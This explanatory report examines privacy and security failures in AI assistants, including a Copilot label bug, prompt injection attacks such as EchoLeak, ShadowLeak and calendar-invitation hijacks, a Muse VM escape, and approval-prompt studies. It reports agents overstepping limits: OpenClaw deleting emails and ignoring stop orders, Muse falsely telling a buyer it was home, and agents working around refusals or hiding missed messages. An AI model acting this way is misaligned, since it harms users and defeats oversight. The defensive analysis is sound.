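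It still defeated the purpose of the policy, which was to keep certain text away from the AI system even when the person asking was allowed to read it. An employer may have promised a client that no AI would process the client's documents, or may worry that a summary will end up in a presentation without its label. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations, although its later statement partly covers this. According to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails*, Microsoft also did not say how many customers were affected.

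Microsoft's claim to ITPro and The Stack that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact" is hard to accept. The policies were still in the administrators' settings, but Copilot didn't follow them for two folders. Office 365 IT Pros argues that Microsoft should have caught this before release, since confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items and that folder is easy to test.

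### What a user could have noticed

Of the cases so far, Microsoft's is the clearest example of an ignored setting. The company and its customers agreed on what the rule meant, so once Microsoft found the fault, it knew what to repair. Google's code, as far as anyone has shown, did what Google intended, so a patch can't settle the two disputes over Gemini. The complaint about the 2025 notice is that Google's intention differed from what users thought they had chosen, and *Thele* is about whether users chose at all.

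The two kinds of problem also call for different checks. A careful Gemini user could have found most of the trouble by looking at settings, provided they looked in all the right places:

| What the user turns off | Effect | What stays possible |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Activity, in Gemini | Google keeps new chats for up to 72 hours; the Gemini app cannot use Gmail | Calls and messages through Phone, Messages and WhatsApp |
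| WhatsApp, under Gemini's Connected Apps | Gemini can't call or send messages with WhatsApp | Reading WhatsApp messages in notifications, if the user has allowed it |
| Notification access for the Google app, in Android's settings | Gemini can't read messages in alerts | Sending messages through connected apps |
| Smart features, in two places in Gmail's settings | Gmail, Chat and Meet stop offering these features | Gemini's connections to apps on the phone |

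The notification switch is the hardest to find. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* lists it under "Special app access" in the phone's own settings, where it is labelled Google rather than Gemini.

A test like Project Bunny would have revealed the Copilot fault, but checking the settings would not have, because they were correct. An employee can send a labelled email about a project with an invented name, then ask Copilot about that name. If Copilot describes the project, it must have read the email, since it could hardly guess the details. This is much better evidence than the assistant's own account of what it can read. The test has to cover every folder, because in January Copilot would have passed with a labelled message in the inbox but failed with the same message in Drafts. A refusal also proves less than a disclosure, because the search may have missed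 the email. Anyone who tested in December would have had to test again after Microsoft's next update.

Official notices were less help. Microsoft's first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages" and didn't mention confidentiality, which The Stack thinks is one reason few people noticed it for two weeks. The author at Office 365 IT Pros, who writes about this software for a living, learned from a reader's comment that his organisation was affected. Ordinary employees would normally have had to wait for their administrators to tell them.

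Both companies' logs have gaps. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* describes an earlier Copilot glitch, criticised in September 2025, that allowed false audit logs. Google's activity page lists a user's interactions with Gemini, but EFF found entries as vague as "Prompted a Communications query". If Keep Activity is off, new chats don't appear on the page, so users who turn it off have less to check.

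An invented name could also give Gmail users a limited test. As with the Signal tests of Muse, Gemini's answer when asked about the name would not show whether it reads mail unasked. The name would have to appear in a suggestion that Ben had not requested. Such a suggestion would be the sort of evidence Wise found missing in *Thele*, but Gemini could read Ben's mail for years without ever making one.

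## When an attacker uses the assistant's access

Microsoft's patch made Copilot follow the employer's rule again. But private data can leak even when every setting works. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger puts instructions in text the assistant reads, such as an email, an invitation, a shared document or a web page. If the assistant follows them, the stranger can use all the access its owner has granted.

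### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

Suppose Ben asks his assistant to summarise his unread mail. The program around the model combines the emails with Ben's request, the developers' instructions and any notes from memory into one long text, with markers showing which part came from Ben and which from an email. Developers train the model to follow instructions only from the right parts. This makes mistakes rarer, but nothing in the model's design prevents them. The model may treat a sentence in an email as though Ben had typed it, even if the sentence's colour makes it invisible to him.

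Websites once had a similar problem. Some pasted visitors' input into database commands, and attackers typed their own commands into the forms. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never runs the input. Nobody has found an equally dependable separation for large language models (LLMs), which have to interpret an email to summarise it. In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* called prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs".

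Permissions don't stop the hijacked model, because its requests still carry Ben's valid token. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may give access to a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised. Ben also has less chance to notice the attack than he would with ordinary phishing, where the attacker has to fool a person, because he has only asked for a summary.

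### Three attacks that companies repaired in 2025

Aim Security, an Israeli firm, disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot on 11 June 2025 and named it EchoLeak. An outsider could exploit it by sending an employee an email, which the employee did not need to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the email's instructions. Its answer then made the employee's browser send some of the internal material to the attacker's server, without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft already had a filter for such instructions, but the email got past it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. It fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May, about four months after Aim reported it, and said no customers had been affected.

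ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's deep research tool, which reads sources and writes a report. The security company Radware connected the tool to a Gmail account and showed that hidden text in one email could make it collect personal details from other emails and send them to an outside address. The tool sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user's computer nor an employer's network would have recorded the transfer. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, OpenAI fixed it in early August, and Radware published its account on 18 September. The flaw does not appear to have received a public severity score.

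The third attack used Google Calendar. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair put instructions into calendar invitations and waited for the user to ask Gemini about the week's events. They demonstrated 14 attacks. Some leaked information from email or revealed the user's location, while others deleted appointments or operated the shutters and boiler in a connected home. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. They told Google in February 2025 and published in August, after Google had added filters and more confirmation prompts. With these protections in place, the researchers lowered their ratings to between very low and medium.

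The calendar attack is the easiest to overlook, because people think of a calendar as their own notes. Ben might refuse to let an assistant browse the web but allow it to read his calendar, without realising that other people can add entries to it too.

Researchers found all three flaws, and there is no public evidence that criminals used them first. The repairs closed specific attack routes, but the underlying weakness was still unsolved when Meta described it that October.

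### How often the attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of such attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 invented tasks, such as managing an online shop, reviewing code or booking something on screen. The attacker controlled one piece of the material the model read. In most tasks, an attack succeeded only if the model did something harmful and also concealed it from the user in its reply.

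In one task, a user asked for urgent emails, and a marketing email with a forged sender contained the injected text. In a successful attack, the model marked a message about a critical contract deadline as read, left it out of the summary and presented the rest as normal. The user would have discovered the attack only after missing the deadline. Most assistants keep a list of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

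Of about 272,000 attempted attacks, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

Even a 0.5% success rate is a risk, because an attacker can make many attempts. Participants in the competition averaged about 585 attempts each. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, but successes in the competition rose roughly in step with attempts and showed no sign of levelling off.

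The average also includes many clumsy attempts. An attacker who finds wording that works can send it to thousands of people, and some wordings worked in 21 of the 41 tasks and on several families of models. But the participants saw the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a real attacker would usually lack. The researchers therefore present their figures as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often real ones succeed.

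The models in that competition date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. A test from October 2026, *INFUSE* (2026), still found that on average 19.6% of attacks compromised the model according to an AI judge, or 15.4% according to a fixed set of checks, in more than 21,000 runs without added defences. The tasks, attacks and scoring differ from Gray Swan's, so these figures don't show that models have become worse. No model refused in more than 1% of runs, so a refusal would seldom have alerted the user to an attack, even one that failed.

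Both tests leave out many of the safeguards around a model in a finished product, such as Meta's classifiers and Sentinel. Meta's entry in the competition was a research model, so its result is not a score for Muse. Gray Swan has kept running the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week contest for attacks on production agents. Attack success rates from that contest would be more useful to someone deciding whether to connect a mailbox.

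### From a web page to Muse's vault

On 20 November 2026, the security firm NebuSec showed that a malicious web page could extract a Muse user's conversations and stored memories, and could also alter the memories (The Hacker News, *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse*, 2026). Muse only had to open the page, and the user saw no approval prompt at any stage. No success rate is available for this attack.

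NebuSec then combined a flaw in Muse's built-in browser with one in Linux to take complete control of the user's virtual machine, exposing nearly everything inside it. Meta had designed the machine so that a tricked agent could not reach the password vault or override Sentinel, but both were on the machine NebuSec now controlled. The researchers did not get into the underlying server or other users' machines, so Meta's separation between customers held.

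NebuSec tested this in a laboratory and says Muse's team fixed every weakness before NebuSec published. Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes or commented when The Hacker News reported the work the next day. It is unclear from NebuSec's account whether anyone's data was taken before the fixes.

Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta's engineers also found several ways out of the virtual machine in the weeks before launch. According to a Meta source and internal documents, at least one could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive company databases. Meta executives wrote in an internal post that the push to fix these problems began on 27 August and took a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched on 8 September, so some of the work probably continued after people had begun connecting their accounts.

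The same anonymous source complained of "half-baked protections" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. This is one person's account of colleagues' opinions, and a rush of repairs before a big launch is not unusual. But the executives' post supports the rest of the story, including "a sudden spike" in reported escapes.

### Malware that borrows the assistant

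Patrick Wardle's attack on the Muse Mac app, which he published on 21 September 2026, required malware already running on the Mac under the user's account, but it did not depend on fooling the language model. The malware could change a hidden setting so that anything the user dictated to Muse went to the attacker instead of Meta, along with the token that controls the assistant.

With that access, Wardle could read what the user dictated and add instructions that Muse trusted. The token also let him read the account's chat history and command Muse directly on any device where the user was signed in. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) describes how he made Muse report his iPhone's exact location, scan for nearby Bluetooth devices and list the smart-home commands it could send. When he had it write messages, it drafted them but did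 not send them.

Wardle's attack used access that Muse's owner had granted, without breaking macOS permissions or Muse's protections in the cloud. He warned that security software might miss the attack because the commands came from a normal signed app. He called it "trivial to turn Muse into the ultimate backdoor" and urged people not to install Muse.

David Singleton, who had also replied to Aten, responded for Meta on 22 September. *Muse Mac App Security Flaw Allows Hackers to Exploit the AI Agent* (Qureshi, 2026) quotes his post, in which he thanked Wardle and called the flaw "a local privilege escalation attack, not a remote exploit". He judged the practical risk to users "quite low" because an attacker first needed malicious code on the Mac. Meta had already issued an update that removed the setting, and Columbus reports that Wardle confirmed the fix that day.

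Singleton was right about the requirement, which makes Wardle's flaw much harder to exploit than one that needs only an email. His estimate of the risk is more debatable. Wardle pointed out that attackers can trick people into running a single command themselves, with nothing to download. Malware is also more dangerous on a Mac that has Muse. Without Muse, a malicious program generally needs its own permission to read the Messages database, and it has no way to request an iPhone's location. If it stole the token, it could use whatever access Muse had to both devices.

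The two kinds of attack need different defences. Deleting the setting stopped Wardle, but a model that never fell for an injected instruction would not have. Nobody can delete the part of a model that reads email, which may partly explain why Meta's repair, which took a day, was faster than Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak. Publicity probably helped too, since Wardle went public without telling Meta first, partly because he thinks that is often the fastest way to get a flaw fixed.

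### Warnings and bounties

Later that week, the technology publication The Information reported another flaw, which a researcher had submitted through Meta's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report security problems. The flaw could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine and the emails and files on it. Meta first classified it as SEV-2, the third-highest of five severity levels, according to a Reuters summary in The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse.

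The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026) also reports Meta's argument that an attack would typically require the user to respond to a prompt or click past a warning. A more noticeable warning might help against that kind of attack, but it would not have stopped NebuSec's web page, which triggered no prompt.

Meta pays up to $300,000 for an escape from the virtual machine, more than twice its top reward for a prompt injection that affects one user. The difference is reasonable because an escape could expose Meta's own systems and many customers at once. Rewards give researchers a reason to report flaws instead of selling them, and this bounty produced a warning within three weeks of launch. But a bounty reveals only flaws that someone finds and chooses to report. A month without reports might mean that Muse had become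 safer, or that researchers had missed flaws or withheld them.

### The Rule of Two and Ben's mailbox

Meta published its Agents Rule of Two on 31 October 2025, ten months before Muse. It is a design rule for agents whose models might fall for an injection, which means all of them. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes material from people the user has no reason to trust.
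- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker who wants to steal data needs a way to get an instruction in, data worth taking and a way to send it out. Meta says that if a task requires all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should provide "another reliable means of validation". The rule develops Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta" and borrows its name from a similar rule for Google's Chromium browser. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on how often attacks on the model succeed. An assistant that cannot send anything will not forward Ben's mail, whether its failure rate is 0.5% or 50%.

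Ben's mailbox has the first two properties at once, because strangers write to it and his private letters are in it. As soon as the assistant can also reply by itself, it breaks the rule. Meta's own example is an email assistant, and it suggests three ways to change the design:

| What the assistant loses | What it can still do for Ben | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mail from people outside a trusted list | Read and answer mail from close friends | Write from a friend's hijacked account |
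| Ben's private mail and other data | Answer strangers' general questions | Make it send nonsense or abuse |
| Sending without approval, except to trusted people | Search, summarise and draft replies | Distort a summary or slip something into a draft |

A trusted list would probably exclude the landlord, whose email Ben wanted to answer. An assistant with no access to his mail could not find that email. Only the last design, which requires him to approve each email, is of much use to him, and it is roughly what he has with Muse. He could then block an injected instruction to forward his inbox to a stranger, provided he read the request first.

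The approval has to cover more than sending email, though, because EchoLeak got data out when the assistant displayed an answer, and ShadowLeak did so through a web request. Meta accounts for this in its example of a travel assistant, which may open only addresses supplied by trusted sources, not ones it has put together itself. A personal agent that can browse freely is hard to restrict in this way. Pogorelec reports that Meta also recommends human confirmation before its newer Muse Wonder models take irreversible actions. A leak is irreversible, but the software may classify it only as opening a page.

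Some harm doesn't require the third property. In the competition's email task, a strict design could have stopped the assistant from marking the deadline message as read, but not from leaving it out of the summary. An assistant that can only read and report can still omit a message, and Ben would have nothing to approve. Meta says the rule does not cover "lower consequence" results such as misinformation in the agent's answer, but a missed contract deadline could harm Ben more than a leaked email.

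Memory also complicates the rule, which applies to one session at a time. Suppose an assistant reads a hostile web page on Monday and saves a false note about Ben's preferences. On Tuesday, it opens his mail in a new session that contains no web pages. That session appears to satisfy the rule, but the saved note brings in the stranger's text. This is a practical concern because NebuSec's attack could alter Muse's memories. A developer could label each note with its origin and treat anything from a web page as untrusted, but would have to keep that label on every later summary of the note.

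Muse has all three properties by design, so Meta's rule requires either human approval or another reliable check. Muse asks for approval only for sensitive actions and relies on Sentinel for much of the rest. NebuSec got private conversations past Sentinel without an approval prompt, so that check was not reliable enough, at least until the repair. Meta warned in 2025 that the rule would be hard to apply to background work, which is much of what Muse does, because stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

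## Approval prompts and spoken instructions: the OpenClaw inbox and the user studies

Meta's Rule of Two falls back on having a person approve the agent's actions. Summer Yue directs alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, at Meta's AI lab. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent she was running on a Mac mini, to wait for her approval, but it began deleting her email anyway.

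According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue told OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue orders it to stop. It carried on, and she wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb".

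### How an instruction gets lost

The failure happened during "compaction" on a large inbox, according to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*. At each step, the agent's software resends the model the user's instructions, the emails opened so far and the result of every action. The model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when the total gets close to that limit, the software compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary, usually written by a model. The summary may record that the agent is clearing out an inbox and has reviewed 300 messages but omit the instruction not to delete any of them, and the agent then continues without that instruction.

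This would explain why weeks of testing gave Yue no warning. Suppose an email takes 400 tokens and the model's limit is 200,000. A test inbox of 50 emails uses a tenth of the limit, so the program never shortens anything, but an inbox of 5,000 emails needs ten times the limit. Dataconomy likewise reports that the large inbox triggered a process that removed her safety constraints. Only the shortened text would prove that her instruction was removed, since a model can also disobey an instruction that is still there.

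An operating-system permission can't disappear in this way because macOS stores it outside the model's text and enforces it itself, as it did in Reece's test. A mail service can enforce a limit too. If Yue had given OpenClaw a read-only token, the service would have rejected every deletion, even when her instruction was no longer in the model's text. She would have had to delete the emails herself, but that is a small inconvenience for someone who wanted only suggestions.

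Her orders to stop were instructions too, so they depended on the agent reading and following them. Going to the Mac mini let her halt the program itself. *Safety and approvals*, the French AI company Mistral's guide to its Work agent, warns that even pressing a stop button may not interrupt an action, and that an action that has already reached an outside service is effectively complete.

OpenClaw later apologised and promised that "It won't happen again", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Unless the program saves that promise and loads it into every later session, the next summary may omit it. A saved rule would survive being summarised, but it would work only if the model obeyed it.

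### "Allow Always"

Seven months later, a Muse user did get an approval prompt, and his answer caused the trouble. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a used keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. He gave it his address as the pickup location and told it to keep its messages "short, casual, and human", according to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*. When Muse's prompt appeared, Robb chose "Allow Always" instead of "Allow One Time".

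Muse accepted an offer of 10 Canadian dollars for the keyboard, which Robb had listed at 15, and sent the buyer, Usman, Robb's address. Usman arrived with his wife and daughter at about 9:15 that evening. Robb was out and knew nothing about it. At 9:27 Muse told Usman "Yep I'm here!", and at 9:38 Usman left and gave Robb a negative rating. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse told Robb about all this late that night.

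David Singleton of Meta first replied that in similar reports, Muse had turned out to be following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb objected that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer had arrived. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) helps reconcile the two accounts. It reports that Robb reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing his address. He had thought he was letting Muse answer questions, and expected it to check with him before accepting an offer or arranging a visit.

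Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". That is probably right, but it gives users little assurance. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel prompts the user only when it finds no policy that covers an action. One tap on "Allow Always" could therefore remove every later prompt about Marketplace messages. Robb consented without understanding what he had agreed to. He says Meta intends to make the prompt clearer.

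Chatbots Behaving Badly reports that Robb also told Muse to stop sharing his address, but when he had friends test it, the address went out again. If the template still contained the address, his instruction in the chat may not have changed the replies.

Better wording would have helped Robb, but not Usman, who thought he was dealing with the seller. Permission settings also don't cover the false claim to be at home, which the language model made up while using access it legitimately had.

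### What people approve

Doubts about permission screens are older than AI assistants. *Android Permissions* (Felt and colleagues, 2012) found that most Android users paid no attention to the permissions an app requested at installation, and that few understood them. *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (Reardon and colleagues, 2019) found that refusing permission did not always work either, because some apps got data such as the phone's location without it. Both problems recurred with Muse, in Robb's prompt and in the Signal messages that Muse read through notifications.

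The most useful evidence about agents comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In August, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

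Yan compared three ways of asking for permission. Some participants allowed or refused every action. Others were asked about only ten actions, because a language model had already approved the other eight, which it judged to be within the task. The rest first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

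| | Asked about everything | Model approves some steps | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Share of prompts for unneeded actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Share of prompts to read private messages that people approved | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People who were asked to approve every action allowed two in five of the actions that nobody had requested. That figure is a little unfair to them, because one of the seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% allowed and many travellers would welcome. Without that call, their approval rate falls to 32%. But a third of them still let the assistant read private messages it did not need.

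More surprisingly, the assistant read the messages of 19 of the 35 people who set rules (54%), even though they had thought about their limits in advance. Among people who were asked about everything, the figure was 35%. Most of the rules left the decision for later, since people chose "ask" for 114 of 140, and they usually said yes when the question came. For private information, ten people chose "never", and the assistant read none of their messages. Two chose "allow". The other 23 chose "ask", and 17 of them let the assistant read their messages.

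Nobody's real messages were at risk, so participants may have approved requests more readily than they would at home. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group that set rules, which weakens the comparison. Participants saw 18 prompts in a couple of minutes, so the results can't show how people respond after months of prompts.

Still, participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, including those in the group that blocked the fewest unneeded actions. Users' sense of control is therefore poor evidence that a permission system works.

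Refusing a prompt can also achieve less than the user expects. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who turned down several requests and watched the agent carry on by another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Each refusal had blocked one action but left the agent's goal unchanged. Similarly, if Ben forbids an assistant to open his messages, it may look for the same appointment in his notifications.

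### Fifty prompts a day

Suppose Ben's assistant takes 50 steps a day, and five of them go beyond what he asked for. If it asks him to approve every step and he behaves like Yan's participants, he spends about eight seconds on each prompt, which adds up to six and a half minutes a day, or 40 hours a year. He approves 40% of the extra steps, so two of the five get through each day.

One broad grant takes him no time after the first tap, and all five steps go through. Prompts are clearly better as long as he reads them. If he gets tired and approves 90% of the prompts, an average of 4.5 of the five steps get through, so they make almost no difference.

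In Yan's study, the model approved eight of the eleven necessary actions and none of the others. If a model approved routine steps that accurately for Ben, he would see about 17 prompts instead of 50. At 12 seconds each, the average in that group, they would take three and a half minutes. At that group's approval rate of 46%, 2.3 unneeded steps would get through. He would have two-thirds fewer interruptions but roughly two more mistakes a week.

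These averages weight all mistakes equally, which is more appropriate for lounge passes than for private messages. An assistant needs only one approval to read a conversation. If it asked Ben for his messages every day and he had an independent 35% chance of agreeing each time, the chance that he would agree at least once in a week would be 1 − 0.65⁷, or about 95%. Real answers aren't independent, because someone who refuses on Monday will probably refuse on Tuesday too, so the true figure is lower. But repeated prompts still give a tired user many chances to agree by mistake, which a remembered "never" would prevent.

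Granting an agent broad access can expose years of data at once. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, that an agent with access to a credit card immediately has all the past transactions.

### The case for asking less often

Meta's executives argued that people who get too many prompts approve them by reflex. Yan's results give this only limited support, because participants who saw fewer prompts did not refuse more of the unneeded actions. The better argument for fewer prompts is that many people won't put up with constant ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had enabled automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session.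 The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because they leave out the sessions that went well. They do suggest that asking users to approve every action may lead them to turn prompts off entirely.

In 31 of the reports, the prompt did not show the user what would happen. For example, it might show a command that runs a script, but not what was in the script. A useful prompt has to describe the result and appear when there is something specific to judge. Robb answered his before there was a buyer. If Muse had asked him that evening whether to accept $10 from Usman and send him the address, Robb would have known the price, the person and the consequence, and could have answered in seconds.

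By default, Mistral's Work requires approval before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected service. Users can reduce the number of prompts by switching off approval for individual functions. Someone in Yue's position could let the agent list emails freely and still approve every deletion. The "Always allow" button lasts only for the session, which would have limited the damage from a hasty tap like Robb's. Work also displays what it requested from each service and what the service returned, which is a much better record than an entry such as "checked email".

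Few products seem to have found a good balance. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Yan cites its finding that current systems often make people choose between repeated approvals and an automatic review they can't inspect.

Some researchers hope that software will learn to answer approval prompts for the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a study of how people make these decisions, intended as a basis for automating them. This may be difficult, because in Yan's data, among people who were asked about everything, the outcome matched the preference they had stated minutes earlier only 75% of the time. Software that had learned their stated preferences perfectly would often have overruled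 their later choices, and it isn't obvious which it should follow.

Automatic approval also depends on correct labels. Yan built a tool that used a language model to sort an agent's functions into categories such as deleting or spending, so that a user's rule could apply to every function in a category. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the tool failed to stop 14% of the functions it should have blocked. Yan concludes that it isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. Mistral's division between functions that read and functions that change something is simpler and easier to get right.

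With that division, however, a product that asks only about changes lets the assistant read private data without checking first. Mistral describes read-only functions as lower risk and usually safe to approve in advance. That is true of the risk of damage, because reading an email doesn't delete it. But 33 of the 35 people who set rules in Yan's study wanted the assistant to ask before accessing private information, or never to access it.

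### Data the task did not need

If users approve reading in advance, their privacy depends on how much the assistant reads and repeats. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025), a benchmark from Meta's research lab, tests this by giving agents realistic tasks on simulated websites and checking whether they use a sensitive detail only when the task requires it. In the landlord example, Ben's reply has to mention that Tuesday doesn't suit him, but not that Ana is having a biopsy.

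Zharmagambetov found that agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude were all prone to using sensitive information they did not need, with no attacker involved. Adding privacy instructions reduced the leaks. Watching the agents work also gave a more realistic measure than questioning the models about privacy, so an assistant that answers such questions sensibly may still leak private information. These models are now old, so their results can't be used to estimate a current assistant's error rate.

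*GapLeak* (November 2026) found that when agents lacked information for a task, they still turned to more sensitive sources that they could reach but were not authorised to use. Telling them to use only what they needed reduced the disclosures but did not eliminate them, and the agents completed fewer tasks. A design called AirGapAgent puts a second model between the agent and the user's data to pass on only what the current task requires. *GapLeak* argues that such designs narrow what an agent is authorised to use but leave everything else within its reach.

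Ben can cut off Muse's access to a source himself by disconnecting it. If he disconnects his calendar before asking Muse to answer the landlord, the biopsy entry can't get into the draft from there. But Muse also can't check when he is busy, so it may offer to let the plumber in on Tuesday morning.

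## Apple's new limits on what Mac apps and AI agents can read

When Ben disconnects his calendar from Muse, he relies on Meta's software to stop accessing it. macOS can block an app regardless of the app's code, but it has given him few options between refusing Full Disk Access and opening almost the whole Mac. Apple is changing this in macOS 27.3, largely because of AI agents. On 7 December 2026, it gave testers the release candidate, which will become the public version if nobody finds more bugs, according to MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026). Most Mac owners therefore did not yet have the new controls.

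### The October notice

On 2 October, Apple announced its plans in a notice to developers, which Heer reproduces. Apple wrote that Full Disk Access "largely sidesteps" the Mac's privacy controls so that backup apps can work, but that some developers were using the permission in ways that could expose files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". In future, users would be able to grant it only through "very explicit user action". Apple gave no date or details, as Pogorelec noted in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026).

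Apple didn't name a developer, but Heer thinks it was clearly responding to Aten's complaint about Muse. Apple also wrote that the risks of such broad access would "grow substantially" as agents became more capable, and acknowledged that an app with this access can compromise the privacy of the people its user talks to. Ana holds the same position, but the controls Apple later built still require consent only from the Mac's owner.

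Developers and reviewers objected at once to the remark about backup apps. Voorhees (2026) wrote "That's nonsense" in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, after checking which apps had Full Disk Access on one MacBook Pro. Only a handful made backups. The others included a news reader, several small utilities, Apple's own image editor Pixelmator Pro and an American football game from Apple's subscription service. Voorhees agreed with Apple about the danger from agents but feared the company would take the permission away from everything except backup software.

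### A warning to investors

A month later, on 3 November, Apple warned about agents in its annual report to the American financial regulator. Agents might act outside the access people had approved, and might make changes or complete transactions that users could not easily undo, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Warns AI Agents Could Exceed Permissions and Trigger Hard-to-Reverse Actions* (2026). The warning covered Apple's own AI systems as well as other companies'. Apple also conceded that it has limited ability to oversee third-party agents, as the Chinese outlet 每经网 reported in *苹果发出警告* (2026). According to the same article, Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said that agents are promising tools but users must know which permissions they have granted.

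American companies list almost everything that might hurt them in these reports, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that Apple has caught agents exceeding their permissions on Macs. It is more useful for showing what Apple thinks could go wrong with Siri, its own assistant, which does not go through the controls Apple introduced two weeks later.

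### What users see in macOS 27.3

Those controls first appeared on 16 November, in the second beta (test version) of macOS 27.3. They cover the accessibility permission, which macOS 27.2 calls "Device Control and Data Access", and the Full Disk Access permission.

Granting an app Full Disk Access now takes considerably more work (Tsai, 2026, *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*). Previously, an app that tried to open a protected folder usually appeared in the Full Disk Access list automatically, and the user only had to flip a switch. In the beta, the user has to click a plus button and find the app on the disk. macOS then offers "Choose Folders" as the default, which limits the app to the folders the user picks. To grant full access instead, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections", click a separate red button for each type of data the app could reach, turn the permission on, enter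 a password and confirm once more. A red stop sign then stays beside the app in the settings for files and folders.

This would have helped Ben, who gave his assistant Full Disk Access to tidy his downloads folder, which was more access than it needed. According to Apple, macOS has had a separate permission for the Downloads folder since version 10.15, but the old procedure didn't steer him towards it. Under the new one, he would have to pass over the narrower permission and then confirm Full Disk Access several times.

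Ben may still not know which folders to choose. macOS gives an app no way to request the access it needs or check what access it has received, so the developer has to explain what the app needs in separate instructions. Apple advises users who aren't sure to contact the developer, so Ben would have to ask Meta how much of his data it should have. Tsai also regrets the lack of a read-only option, which means that an app that only needs to read a folder can also change it.

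Apple has split the accessibility permission in two. "Accessibility" is now for assistive technology, such as screen readers and voice control. "System & App Protection Override" is for other software that operates the Mac, including AI agents. Users can choose which apps this other software may control. Hackett (2026) cites 9to5Mac's example of a user who allows Mail but not Messages, in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*. Users can also require an app to ask permission every time, and a blue indicator appears in the menu bar while one app is controlling another.

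A user can still let an agent override everything. Apple warns in a support page that such an app can see every window, including background windows, and capture every keystroke (quoted in Viticci, 2026, *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*).

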